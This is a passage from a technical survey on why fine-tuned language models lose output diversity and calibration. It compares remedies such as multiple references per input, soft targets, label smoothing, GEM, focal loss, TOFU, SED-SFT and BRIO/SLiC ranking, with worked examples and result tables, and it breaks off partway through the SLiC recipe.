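The Instruct lineage of Olmo 3 lost 66 points of diversity, 28 of them during DPO and RL. Cross-entropy training on single references cannot be the direct cause of those 28 points, about two fifths of the total, because they were lost after supervised fine-tuning. In the Think lineage, almost all of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, but that sets only an upper limit on how much single references contributed. The researchers did not vary the number of targets per prompt, and two teacher models that write alike could produce the same loss of diversity even with many targets per prompt.

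*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests the supervised stage more cleanly because some of its models had only been pretrained. Their outputs still became less varied after fine-tuning, so earlier preference tuning cannot be the whole explanation. The paper attributes this to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting what they learned in pretraining. Both can happen without single references, although having only one output per input makes rare patterns easier to miss. One of the main datasets, Alpaca, also consists of machine-written responses, so narrow data may have contributed to the loss of variety.

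The best evidence against blaming single references in general is the survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, in which training on one human answer per prompt brought narrow models close to the human level of variety. The prompts were very similar and the answers were single letters, so the result may not carry over to summaries. Still, it suggests that single references do the most harm when a dataset is small, its inputs have little in common and the model trains on it for many passes. In large general-purpose models, similar machine-written targets and preference tuning probably cause more of the narrowing than single references do, but nobody can measure each cause's share precisely without running step four on the same model.

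## Training on several outputs per input

The most direct remedy for single references is to collect more for each input. If a model memorizes its training outputs and gives each one a probability equal to its share of the references for that input, its expected collision ratio on the shop sentence is 3.3 with one reference, 1.6 with four and 1.15 with sixteen. A model that learns from similar inputs starts closer to 1, so extra references help it less. Extra references also cost money that could have paid for new inputs.

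### Simulated references in translation

Translation datasets rarely have several references per sentence, so Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, generated them with a paraphraser, a model that rewrites English sentences. They trained small translation models on 12 datasets of 8,000 to 47,000 sentence pairs. Half of the time, they used the original reference and the usual loss. The other half, the paraphraser rewrote the reference one token at a time, and the translation model q learned from the paraphraser's whole distribution over the next token:

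$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{v} p_{\mathrm{para}}(v \mid y, y'_{<i})\,\log q(v \mid x, y'_{<i})$$

Here x is the source sentence, y is the original reference, and y′ is the paraphrase, whose first i − 1 tokens have already been generated. If the reference is B, "The store is closed today", the paraphraser might assign a probability of 0.6 to "store" and 0.4 to "shop" after "The". Training pushes the translation model toward these probabilities. The paraphraser then samples one of the two words and continues from it, so each pass over the data can produce a different paraphrase.

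BLEU scores rose by 1.2 to 7.0 points, with the largest gain on Indonesian, from 5.3 to 12.3. Adding one fixed, sampled paraphrase of each reference to the Indonesian data raised the score only to 8.0. Sampling new paraphrases throughout training raised it to 11.6, even with the ordinary loss. Most of the improvement therefore came from the number of different paraphrases, and the full token distributions added less.

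The gains shrank as the datasets grew. On Bengali, the method added 3.7 points with 25,000 sentence pairs, 0.8 with 100,000 and a statistically insignificant 0.1 with 132,000. This would be expected if similar sentences in a larger dataset already supply the missing wordings.

BLEU does not measure calibration, and the method can make calibration worse by changing the target distribution. Suppose the references for the shop sentence are random draws from translators, but the paraphraser returns all four translations equally often. Mixing references and paraphrases in equal parts gives average targets of 0.325, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.175, instead of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that learned these targets perfectly would be over-dispersed, with a collision ratio of 0.88.

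### Dividing a budget between prompts and responses

Amin and colleagues worked out when a second response to an old prompt is worth more than a new prompt. Take a dataset of N prompts with K responses each. For any fixed model, the average loss on the dataset is an estimate of the model's expected loss, and the variance of that estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y \mid x}}{N K}.$$

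The prompt variance V_x measures how much the expected loss differs from prompt to prompt. The response variance V_{y|x} measures how much the loss differs between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. On the shop sentence, a perfectly calibrated model has a loss of 0.92 for A and 2.30 for D, and the variance of the loss over the four translations is 0.18.

Averaging over K independent responses per prompt divides the response variance by K, and averaging over N prompts divides both the response variance and the variance between prompts by N. Adding more responses to the same prompts therefore reduces only the response variance.

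If the total number of pairs, NK, is fixed, the second term is the same for every K and the first is smallest when K is 1, so a thousand prompts with one response each are better than 250 prompts with four. Several responses per prompt make sense only if prompts cost more than responses, as they often do when people write the prompts and a model writes the responses.

Let a prompt cost C_p and a response C_r. A budget of B buys N = B/(C_p + K C_r) prompts, so the variance becomes

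$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V_x + \frac{V_{y \mid x}}{K}\right)\bigl(C_p + K C_r\bigr).$$

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on K. One is proportional to V_x C_r K and grows with K, and the other is proportional to V_{y|x} C_p / K and shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of responses:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y \mid x}}{V_x} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

On Gold, a dataset of instructions and responses, the response variance was 0.751 times the prompt variance. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, K* is the square root of 7.51, or 2.74. The table shows what happens with a budget equal to the cost of 1,430 responses.

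| Responses per prompt | Prompts the budget buys | Variance relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 119 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 102 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 79 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 55 | 1.41 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from adding a second response per input. Two to four responses work about equally well, and eight work slightly worse than one.

Because K must be a whole number, two responses per prompt are better than one only if V_{y|x}/V_x exceeds 2C_r/C_p. At equal costs, the response variance would have to be more than twice the prompt variance. Amin and colleagues measured this ratio in four real datasets, and the highest was 1.1.

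To estimate the ratio, they suggest generating 8 to 16 responses to each of 50 to 100 prompts and scoring them with an existing model. The spread of scores within each prompt gives the response variance. The spread between the prompts' average scores gives the prompt variance, after subtracting the part due to having only a few responses per prompt.

In a simulation with a known true distribution, the formula gave a best K of 5.3, and the test loss was lowest at about 6 to 8. The formula is a rougher guide for language models because it describes how precisely a dataset measures a fixed model's loss, not how good a trained model's probabilities are. Part of both variances comes from how unpredictable the references are, which adds the same amount to every model's loss and so doesn't affect which model fits best.

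### Results with one to sixteen responses

Amin and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 800 Gold prompts, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen responses per prompt. For every model, the loss on held-out references fell with each increase in the number of responses. The total drop from 1 to 16 responses ranged from 0.071 to 0.160 per token across the models.

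For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the loss fell by 0.115, from 1.556 to 1.441. Because the loss is an average per token, this reduction multiplies the probability of a typical 100-token reference by about 100,000.

If the improvement followed the response term of the variance law, each doubling of K would help half as much as the one before. The reductions for this model shrank much more slowly, from 0.041 to 0.027, 0.026 and 0.021. Repetition may be the reason. All runs had the same number of training steps, so the model with one response per prompt trained on each response 16 times as often as the model with sixteen. The researchers call this design conservative because it gives the smaller datasets more passes. But extra passes over 800 pairs encourage memorization, so the design may have exaggerated the benefit of extra responses.

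The number of prompts also stayed the same, so the run with 16 responses had 16 times as many training pairs. The experiment shows that extra responses help when added to the existing data, but not that they are a better use of the budget than new prompts.

The researchers also compared one and two responses per prompt on four datasets, using the same Llama model. The second-to-last column is based on the assumption that a prompt costs ten times as much as a response.

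| Dataset | Training prompts | Response variance ÷ prompt variance | Best K | Fall in loss with a second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 800 | 1.102 | 3.32 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 800 | 0.751 | 2.74 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 1,600 | 0.136 | 1.17 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 1,200 | 0.122 | 1.10 | 1.8% |

The two datasets with high ratios gained the most, as the law predicts. They also had the fewest prompts, and small datasets would probably gain more from extra pairs of any kind. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

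The test with paraphrased prompts showed that similar prompts can partly replace extra responses. The paraphrases helped most when their responses were distinct, though the loss was only 0.014 lower than with nearly identical responses. Training on four responses to each of the four paraphrases (16 pairs per item) lowered the loss by 0.125, compared with 0.075 for one distinct response to each.

### Why a lower loss is not yet calibration

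When models are compared on the same held-out references, a lower loss indicates a smaller KL divergence. But the loss doesn't show how much divergence remains or whether the model's distribution is too narrow or too wide.

The diversity scores suggest that mode collapse was not the main problem on Gold. The researchers sampled 16 responses per test prompt and measured the average embedding distance between them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance was 0.301 after training on one response per prompt and 0.287 after training on sixteen. If training on single responses had made the model too narrow, adding more should have increased the distance. The small decrease could be noise, or the model trained on single responses could have put more probability on poor outputs. Deciding between these explanations would require the same distance for pairs of references, which would give the collision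 ratio with a similarity score.

The programming results are no clearer. On CodeContests, the model solved 14% of problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained on one response per input, 17% with two and 13% with four. With 100 test problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing which responses to keep

When developers generate many candidate responses and choose at random which ones to train on, they preserve the candidates' distribution because the choice does not depend on content. If a generator produces each translation of the shop sentence as often as the translators do, each randomly kept translation has a 40% chance of being A, whether developers keep one or four of ten candidates. On average, the gradient is therefore the same as it would be over all possible candidates, and keeping more responses only reduces its noise.

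Keeping the highest-scoring candidates changes the distribution, as in the example of the editor who prefers D. On Gold, which has 64 candidates per prompt, training on the best one gave a held-out loss of 1.602 and a diversity score of 0.259, compared with 1.556 and 0.301 for a random one. The random response gave a lower loss on the other three datasets too. Keeping more of the top candidates lowers the loss but does not remove the bias. With the best sixteen, the loss was 1.483, compared with 1.441 for sixteen random ones. The models trained on top-scoring responses did get higher rewards, so training on them is sensible for a developer who wants good outputs more than representative ones.

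Selecting for variety also distorts the frequencies. Amin and colleagues propose a method that adds responses one at a time, each time choosing the one that best covers the candidates not yet represented. They prove that if the similarity score separates the kinds of response perfectly and quality is ignored, the method picks one of every kind before it repeats any. For the shop sentence, the first four picks would be A, B, C and D, which makes the target probability of each 0.25. Removing duplicates has the same effect. If ten translators split 4, 3, 2 and 1 across the four translations, it leaves one copy of each and loses the information about which wordings are more common.

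The distortion can be mild. With sixteen responses per prompt on Gold, selecting for variety gave a loss of 1.446, almost the same as random selection, and a higher diversity score of 0.333. Random selection is still the safer default for calibration.

### Full distributions against single draws

Adding more outputs per input brings the training data closer to the full target distribution. When the full distribution is known, a model can be trained on it directly, so researchers can measure what is lost by training on single draws. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* does this with requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread.

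The soft-target method lists the valid outputs with their probabilities and converts them into a target for every token. After a partial output s, the target for the next token v is

$$t(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of outputs that begin with } s \text{ followed by } v}{\text{total probability of outputs that begin with } s}.$$

After "The shop is", for example, outputs A and C are still possible, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, so the target for "closed" is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The loss is the KL divergence from these targets to the model's probabilities. The hard-target method draws one output at random each time the prompt comes up and trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy.

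For one next-token choice, single draws give the same gradient on average as soft targets, but with more noise. Suppose a model gives "shop" and "store" 0.5 each after "The", when the correct probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. With soft targets, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of "shop" is always −0.17. With single draws, it is either −0.5 or +0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.47, almost three times the size of the average. Averaging over 32 independent draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.08.

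The researchers trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 1,988 prompts covering 24 families of distributions. They then tested each model on 12 other families, drawing 1,000 numbers per prompt. The error is the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target distribution, divided by the width of the target's middle 90%.

| Model | Before | Soft targets | Single draws |
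|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

The error typically fell by a factor of two to four across the models, in tests on new families and on new parameter values for familiar ones. In the main experiment, the single-draw method took 1,988 training steps and the soft-target method took 189. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of steps, they found no statistically significant difference.

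The models trained only on individual numbers, not on the probabilities, and still learned to sample about as well as models trained on the full distribution. They did so even for families that were not in the training data. This is strong evidence that a single draw is an adequate training target.

The main experiment is weaker evidence about single-reference datasets because each prompt appeared 32 times, with a newly drawn number each time. A fixed dataset has one draw per input, and every further pass repeats it. The experiment therefore supports attributing poor calibration to repetition rather than to the use of single outputs as such. The prompts also shared one template, which made it easy for the model to apply what it learned from one prompt to another.

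Some of the improvement carried over to requests with no stated distribution. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday 80% of the time when asked for a random day of the week. After training by either method, the share of its most common answer fell to about 40%, still far above the one in seven that a uniform choice would give. For 8 of the 12 models, the share of distinct answers to such requests rose significantly under both methods.

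The new answers were not always good. When asked for an African capital, the soft-target version of Qwen3-14B sometimes gave Lagos as the capital of Nigeria, but the capital is Abuja. On a benchmark that rewards answers that are both different and good, GPT-OSS-20B's answers became more varied, but its score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with soft targets and to 2.6 with single draws.

The clearest decline was on grade-school maths problems, where scores dropped substantially, possibly because training on bare numbers taught the models to answer without working through the steps. Most models also did worse on a set of five short tests of general ability, though Qwen3-14B improved under both methods. The models' loss on ordinary text mostly stayed the same or improved, so the training had not simply flattened all their probabilities.

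Soft targets need a complete list of outputs with their probabilities, which nobody has for a translation or a summary. The 2020 translation work used a paraphraser to estimate this distribution. For most text, randomly sampled human outputs are more reliable, even if there are only a few.

### Paraphrases that expose wrong answers

Training on several wordings can also affect how a model distributes probability among different answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) uses this effect to catch errors that semantic entropy misses because the model repeats the same wrong answer. On one set of reading questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same output in all ten runs for about 12% of the questions it got wrong.

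In one study, researchers had a language model write nine variants of each reference answer, one at a time, and told it to make each different from the earlier ones. They used another prompt to have a model check that all the variants meant the same thing, and discarded the whole set if any did not. They then fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on the remaining sets, giving every wording equal weight.

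Fine-tuning made wrong answers vary in meaning, which was unexpected because all the training answers to a question had the same meaning. When asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in the 2016 Super Bowl (white), one model answered "Orange" nine times out of nine before fine-tuning. Afterwards, its answers included silver and blue, deep blue, crimson and gold, and black and gold. On questions a model could answer correctly, such as one about splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, the wording varied but the meaning mostly stayed the same.

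Training on paraphrases made errors easier to detect. With a threshold that let through 80% of correct answers, the share of wrong answers let through fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on one dataset and from 30.3% to 22.4% on another. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on one answer, training on paraphrases gave a higher AUROC in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain was only 0.012. Part of the improvement over the original models therefore came from fine-tuning itself.

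Accuracy on trivia questions also fell. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it dropped from 69% to 61% after training on paraphrases and to 56% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that makes more mistakes may also make more that are easy to detect, which makes it harder to compare AUROC before and after training.

None of this shows that the models became calibrated, and the Broncos example suggests they may not have. If a model spreads its probability over several colours, orange should probably get a fair share because it is one of the team's main colours, but none of the nine new samples included it.

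### The generator's habits

In most of these experiments, language models wrote the extra outputs. This makes it practical to collect several outputs per input, but the trained model learns how often the generator produces each output, not how often people do. Amin and colleagues prove that if the generator's distribution is within a total variation distance δ of the target, the resulting bias in the expected training loss is at most δ times the largest possible loss. This limit does not depend on the number of prompts or responses, so collecting more of either does not reduce the bias.

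Suppose the generator assigns overcommitted probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to translations of the shop sentence. Its squared errors sum to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.14. Estimating the shares by counting n human translations gives an expected squared error of 0.70/n, which is also 0.14 when n is five. By this measure, five human translations estimate the shares as accurately as an unlimited number of outputs from this generator, and six estimate them more accurately.

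The instructions to the generator can distort the frequencies further. A request for nine different wordings produces some that are rare or awkward, and these get the same weight as the natural one. After such training, one model that Li and colleagues tested changed its most confident answer to the hydrogen question from "Water" to "Water electrolyte pair", which nobody would write. The dataset of paraphrased prompts has a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote it with instructions to take a different approach in each response, so the dataset doesn't reflect even Claude's own natural frequencies.

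Held-out loss cannot show whether training on machine-made outputs has improved calibration toward people if the test references come from the same source. Small open models wrote the Gold responses, so a lower loss on Gold means a better imitation of those models. Measuring calibration toward people requires human outputs that were not used in training. If the generator is the only affordable source, sampling each response independently at temperature 1 and keeping duplicates at least avoids adding distortions from the sampling procedure to those of the generator.

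## Changing the training objective when only one output is available

Developers who have only one reference output per input can still change the training objective. Some methods give the reference only part of the target probability. Others have the model generate candidate outputs and train it to rank them by how closely they resemble the reference. Most of the designers wanted to make outputs better or more varied, rather than to match how often people produce each one.

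### Label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If y is the reference token, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary and ε the smoothing rate, the target for token v is

$$t(v) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[v = y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}.$$

Label smoothing commonly uses a rate of 0.1, which is divided equally among all tokens in the vocabulary. The reference token also receives a share, so its target probability is just over 0.9. A plausible alternative such as "store" gets no more of the 0.1 than "banana" does, even though the usual argument for label smoothing, which Zhao and colleagues repeat, is that the reference is only one of many possible outputs.

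After "The", a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly gives "shop" 0.60 and "store" 0.30, instead of 0.67 and 0.33. Valid words lose the same tenth of their probability at every position, even where only one word is possible. Each shop translation has five words and an end marker, so its probability is multiplied by 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The four translations end up with 0.21, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.05. Their proportions are right, but 47% of the probability is on strings nobody would write, and the collision ratio is 0.28. If the outputs are 20 tokens long, all the valid ones together keep at most about 12% of the probability.

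The early evidence for smoothing came from predictions of single tokens, where this problem is small. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained an English–German translation model with a smoothing rate of 0.1 and measured the calibration of its next-token predictions when the preceding tokens were correct. Smoothing lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.056 to 0.019 and improved translation quality. Adjusting the temperature of the unsmoothed model instead lowered ECE to 0.018.

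However, the smoothed model had a worse log loss on held-out references than the unsmoothed model did at any temperature the researchers chose. Log loss, unlike ECE, evaluates the whole distribution. Smoothing therefore corrected the model's confidence in its most probable word but made the distribution as a whole less accurate.

Müller and colleagues also found that smoothing removes information about which wrong answers are nearly right. They trained a student image classifier to imitate a teacher classifier's probabilities on handwritten digits. The student's error rate was 0.91% when the teacher had been trained on smoothed labels and 0.74% when it had not, even though the teacher trained on smoothed labels was more accurate. In text, the answers counted as wrong include other valid outputs, so a similar loss of information could do more harm.

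### What smoothing does to whole outputs

*DC-MBR* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed how badly the errors compound in translation by comparing beam search with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. Beam search depends mainly on the ranking of the tokens, which smoothing hardly changes, while minimum Bayes risk decoding depends on what the model samples. The table gives English–German scores on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, with 50 samples per sentence.

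| Smoothing rate | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Minimum Bayes risk, lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 69.4 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 21.0 | 69.8 |

A developer who looked only at beam search would see no problem. Judging by the last column, the damage appears mostly reversible. With a vocabulary of 50,000, sampling at temperature 0.8 would reduce the misplaced probability after "The" from 10% to 0.5% and leave "shop" at 0.70 and "store" at 0.29.

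Smoothing also favours short outputs, because each extra token multiplies an output's probability by another 0.9. If an input has only one valid translation, 125 tokens long, a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly gives it a probability of 0.9¹²⁵, or about two in a million. The end marker has about the same probability at the first position, so any longer translation would be less likely than an empty one. *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) corrected for this bias when generating translations and gained up to 0.3 BLEU points with a beam of 4 and up to 2.8 with a beam of 200.

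Even the good token-level results depend on the preceding words being correct. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* that translation models trained with label smoothing remain badly calibrated when they continue their own text.

A natural fix is to give the spare probability to better candidates. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016) describes unigram smoothing, which divides it in proportion to how common each token is. For the shop sentence, this would favour words like "of" over "store". Zhao and colleagues mention a later method that smooths over well-formed sequences close in meaning to the reference. This is much closer to what single-reference training needs, but it requires a source of such sequences, like the paraphraser in the 2020 translation work.

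### Smoothing in fine-tuned language models

Interest in smoothing revived when researchers noticed that instruction tuning makes language models overconfident. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The table shows ECE without and with smoothing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

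| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.071, 0.014 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.038, 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343, 0.125 | 0.341, 0.020 | 0.353, 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. Smoothing helped much less in Llama models with one and three billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small internal vectors from which these models compute scores for a large vocabulary. These vectors limit how far one token's score can rise above the rest, so the models cannot become very overconfident. Smoothing does not reduce underconfidence.

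*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same overconfidence after tuning in every language tested, including some that were probably not in the tuning data. It also proposes smoothing as a remedy.

This is good evidence that smoothing improves correctness calibration on multiple-choice questions. But these tests score only a short list of answers, so they don't measure any probability that smoothing shifts to gibberish over a 200-token response. Someone who fine-tunes a summarizer with smoothing should therefore check its samples as well as its ECE.

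Smoothing can also be applied to only some examples. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided fine-tuning questions into those a model could already answer (known) and those it could not (unknown). They trained Llama3-8B on mixtures of the two, and calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose. Accuracy on known questions levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together on unknown questions.

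Deleting known examples gave inconsistent results, so the researchers kept them and added a smoothing penalty to the loss on those examples. During training, an example counts as known if its loss is below a threshold, which they update as the model learns. This rule agreed with slower repeated sampling on about 99% of multiple-choice examples and 84% of open-ended ones. For Llama3-8B, the method reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Like ordinary smoothing, it is meant to improve correctness calibration, but it leaves the targets unchanged for examples the model has not yet learned.

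### GEM

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a loss called GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximization. Their complaint about cross-entropy is that it lowers even sensible alternatives, such as "tea" in "I like coffee", and never stops until the reference has all the probability. The GEM loss for one token is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GEM}} = -\log q_y + \sum_v s_v \log q_v, \qquad s_v \propto q_v^{1/\beta}.$$

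Here q is the model's distribution, and s is a sharpened copy of it that the gradient treats as fixed. The parameter β lies between 0 and 1. The first term has the derivative q_a − 1[a = y] with respect to the score of token a, and the second has s_a − q_a, so the total is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GEM}}}{\partial z_a} = s_a - \mathbf{1}[a = y].$$

This is the cross-entropy gradient with s in place of q. Suppose the four shop translations are single tokens and a model with the correct probabilities trains on C. Cross-entropy changes the scores of A, B, C and D by −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10. GEM with β = 0.7 changes them by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, so it lowers the rare translation D less than cross-entropy does and the common translations A and B more. As β approaches 0, GEM lowers only the token with the highest score, and the updates stop once that token is the reference.

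*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the 2026 study of why fine-tuned models lose variety, proves that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy at a changed temperature. Over many random references the average gradient is s − p, which is zero when the sharpened copy matches the target distribution p. The model itself is then flatter than the target:

$$q^*(v) \propto p(v)^{\beta}$$

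At β = 0.7, the value Li and colleagues used, the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.13. GEM works token by token, which flattens the distribution for the shop sentence more, to 0.32, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.18, and gives a collision ratio of 0.89. A perfectly trained GEM model is over-dispersed by design, and recovering the translators' frequencies would require sampling from it at a temperature of 0.7. Real fine-tuning usually stops well before this optimum, so a GEM model also differs from a cross-entropy model sampled at a higher temperature.

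GEM met its designers' goals when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of machine-written responses. The entropy of the model's distribution was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On programming problems, the share solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, while success on a single attempt stayed the same. Average scores on six general tests fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy, which indicates less forgetting with GEM. Without the entropy of the dataset's own responses, it is unclear which model's entropy was closer to correct.

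### Focal loss and TOFU

Focal loss, which researchers first used to detect objects in images, reduces the weight of tokens that the model already predicts well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{focal}} = -(1 - q_y)^{\gamma} \log q_y$$

With γ = 2, a reference token with a probability of 0.9 has about 3% of its usual influence on training, while one with a probability of 0.1 has 122%. This slows memorization because tokens that the model has nearly memorized barely change its weights. It should also help the model learn rare patterns.

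However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so even unlimited data would not lead to the right probabilities. When translators choose "The" 90% of the time and "Today" 10% of the time, the expected loss at γ = 2 is lowest when the model gives "The" a probability of about 0.69. The same calculation through the rest of the sentence gives the four translations probabilities of 0.22, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.31, which makes D, the rarest, the most likely.

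*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes two causes for lost variety, forgetting and the neglect of rare patterns, and introduces TOFU (tempered focal loss) to counter both. TOFU multiplies the GEM gradient by the focal weight, so with the same γ it flattens the probabilities for each token choice even more than focal loss does.

The study compared these losses on six models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The results below are for Mistral-12B on short stories. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between outputs for the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 5.

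| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 |

The last row shows another loss designed for diversity. Its stories had by far the least overlap because they were bad, so diversity alone is not a good way to judge these methods.

TOFU's extra variety is useful when a program can check many attempts. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% at least once when trained with TOFU, compared with 81.7% when trained with cross-entropy. But its average success per attempt was 46.8% with TOFU and 60.1% with cross-entropy, so TOFU is much worse for anyone who wants a single answer.

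### SED-SFT

Variety is harmful where only one token makes sense, such as a digit in the middle of a calculation. SED-SFT therefore adds a penalty only at positions where the model seems to have a real choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q_y + \lambda M \left(q_y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

M is 1 where the model's k most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. With the preferred settings, k = 2 and λ = 1, the penalty applies to the 30% of positions where the top two tokens have the lowest combined probability. It would not penalize a calibrated model on the shop sentence, because that sentence never has more than two possible continuations.

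Chen, Liu and Meng describe the penalty as pulling the reference token's probability toward 0.5. At λ = 1 it is too weak to do so against a single repeated reference, because the slope of the combined loss with respect to q_y, −1/q_y + 2q_y − 1, is negative for every probability below 1. At q_y = 0.9 the penalty cancels 72% of the upward push, so SED-SFT slows memorization but does not prevent it.

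The main experiments used two instruction-tuned models and eight maths benchmarks. Self-BLEU on one set of competition problems was 43.1 with cross-entropy and 35.6 with the alternative objective. After fine-tuning, average accuracy was slightly lower with the alternative objective than with cross-entropy. After subsequent reinforcement learning, it was higher, at 57.2% against 56.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 37.7% against 35.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

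The Llama gain disappeared when the penalty was applied to 50% or 20% of positions instead of 30%. Both settings gave about 35.7%, no better than cross-entropy. The researchers compared the settings on the same benchmarks as the main result, so part of the gain may come from picking the best one.

### Whether cross-entropy needs replacing

GEM, TOFU and SED-SFT all assume that cross-entropy makes the range of a model's outputs too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues contrast these methods with their own finding that plain fine-tuning, given enough data, brought the spread of models' outputs close to the human level, whether it started above or below that level.

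The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The studies of new losses compare fine-tuned models with each other or with the base model, whose extra variety includes many poor outputs. So a rise in Self-BLEU from 11 to 22 could mean that a model has moved toward the target distribution or away from it. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people, but mostly on short survey answers and with far more data for each kind of prompt than a typical instruction dataset has.

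The strongest argument for cross-entropy is that its optimum is the target distribution and its random errors shrink as data accumulates. The optimum of GEM or focal loss stays too flat however much data there is. With little data, a flattening loss may come closer to the right spread because its bias offsets the narrowness caused by memorization, but this depends on luck and tuning. Anyone who relies on it should measure the collision ratio against several human outputs per input, on at least a small set of inputs.

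### Ranking candidates by closeness to the reference

Softened targets still involve only one real output. The alternative is to have the model generate several outputs and compare them. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu, Radev and Neubig, 2022), a paper on summarization, argues for this because ordinary training assumes a one-point target distribution, which gives the reference all the probability and every other summary none. Such a target treats a summary with one clumsy phrase the same as a summary of the wrong article. Earlier studies had found that a model's sequence probabilities can correlate only weakly with quality.

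This is correct about what a model can memorize from one training pair, but it leaves out what the model can learn from similar inputs. The model can learn little this way from long summaries of unrelated articles.

BRIO sorts a model's candidate summaries by their similarity to the reference, using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, or a similar score. It then trains the model to give better candidates higher probability, alongside the usual cross-entropy loss. For candidates sorted from best to worst, the ranking loss is

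$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{list}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; \delta\,(j-i) - \log q(\hat y_i \mid x) + \log q(\hat y_j \mid x)\bigr).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better candidate's log probability exceeds the other's by at least δ times the difference in their ranks. The same model thus generates and evaluates the candidates, as *Abstractive Text Summarization Using the BRIO Training Paradigm* (2023) says of a later application.

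### SLiC step by step

Zhao and colleagues developed this idea into sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC, in the same year. Their recommended recipe is:

1. Fine-tune a model on single references with cross-entropy, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity on validation data.
2. Use beam search to generate several candidates for each training input.
3. Score each candidate's similarity to the reference.
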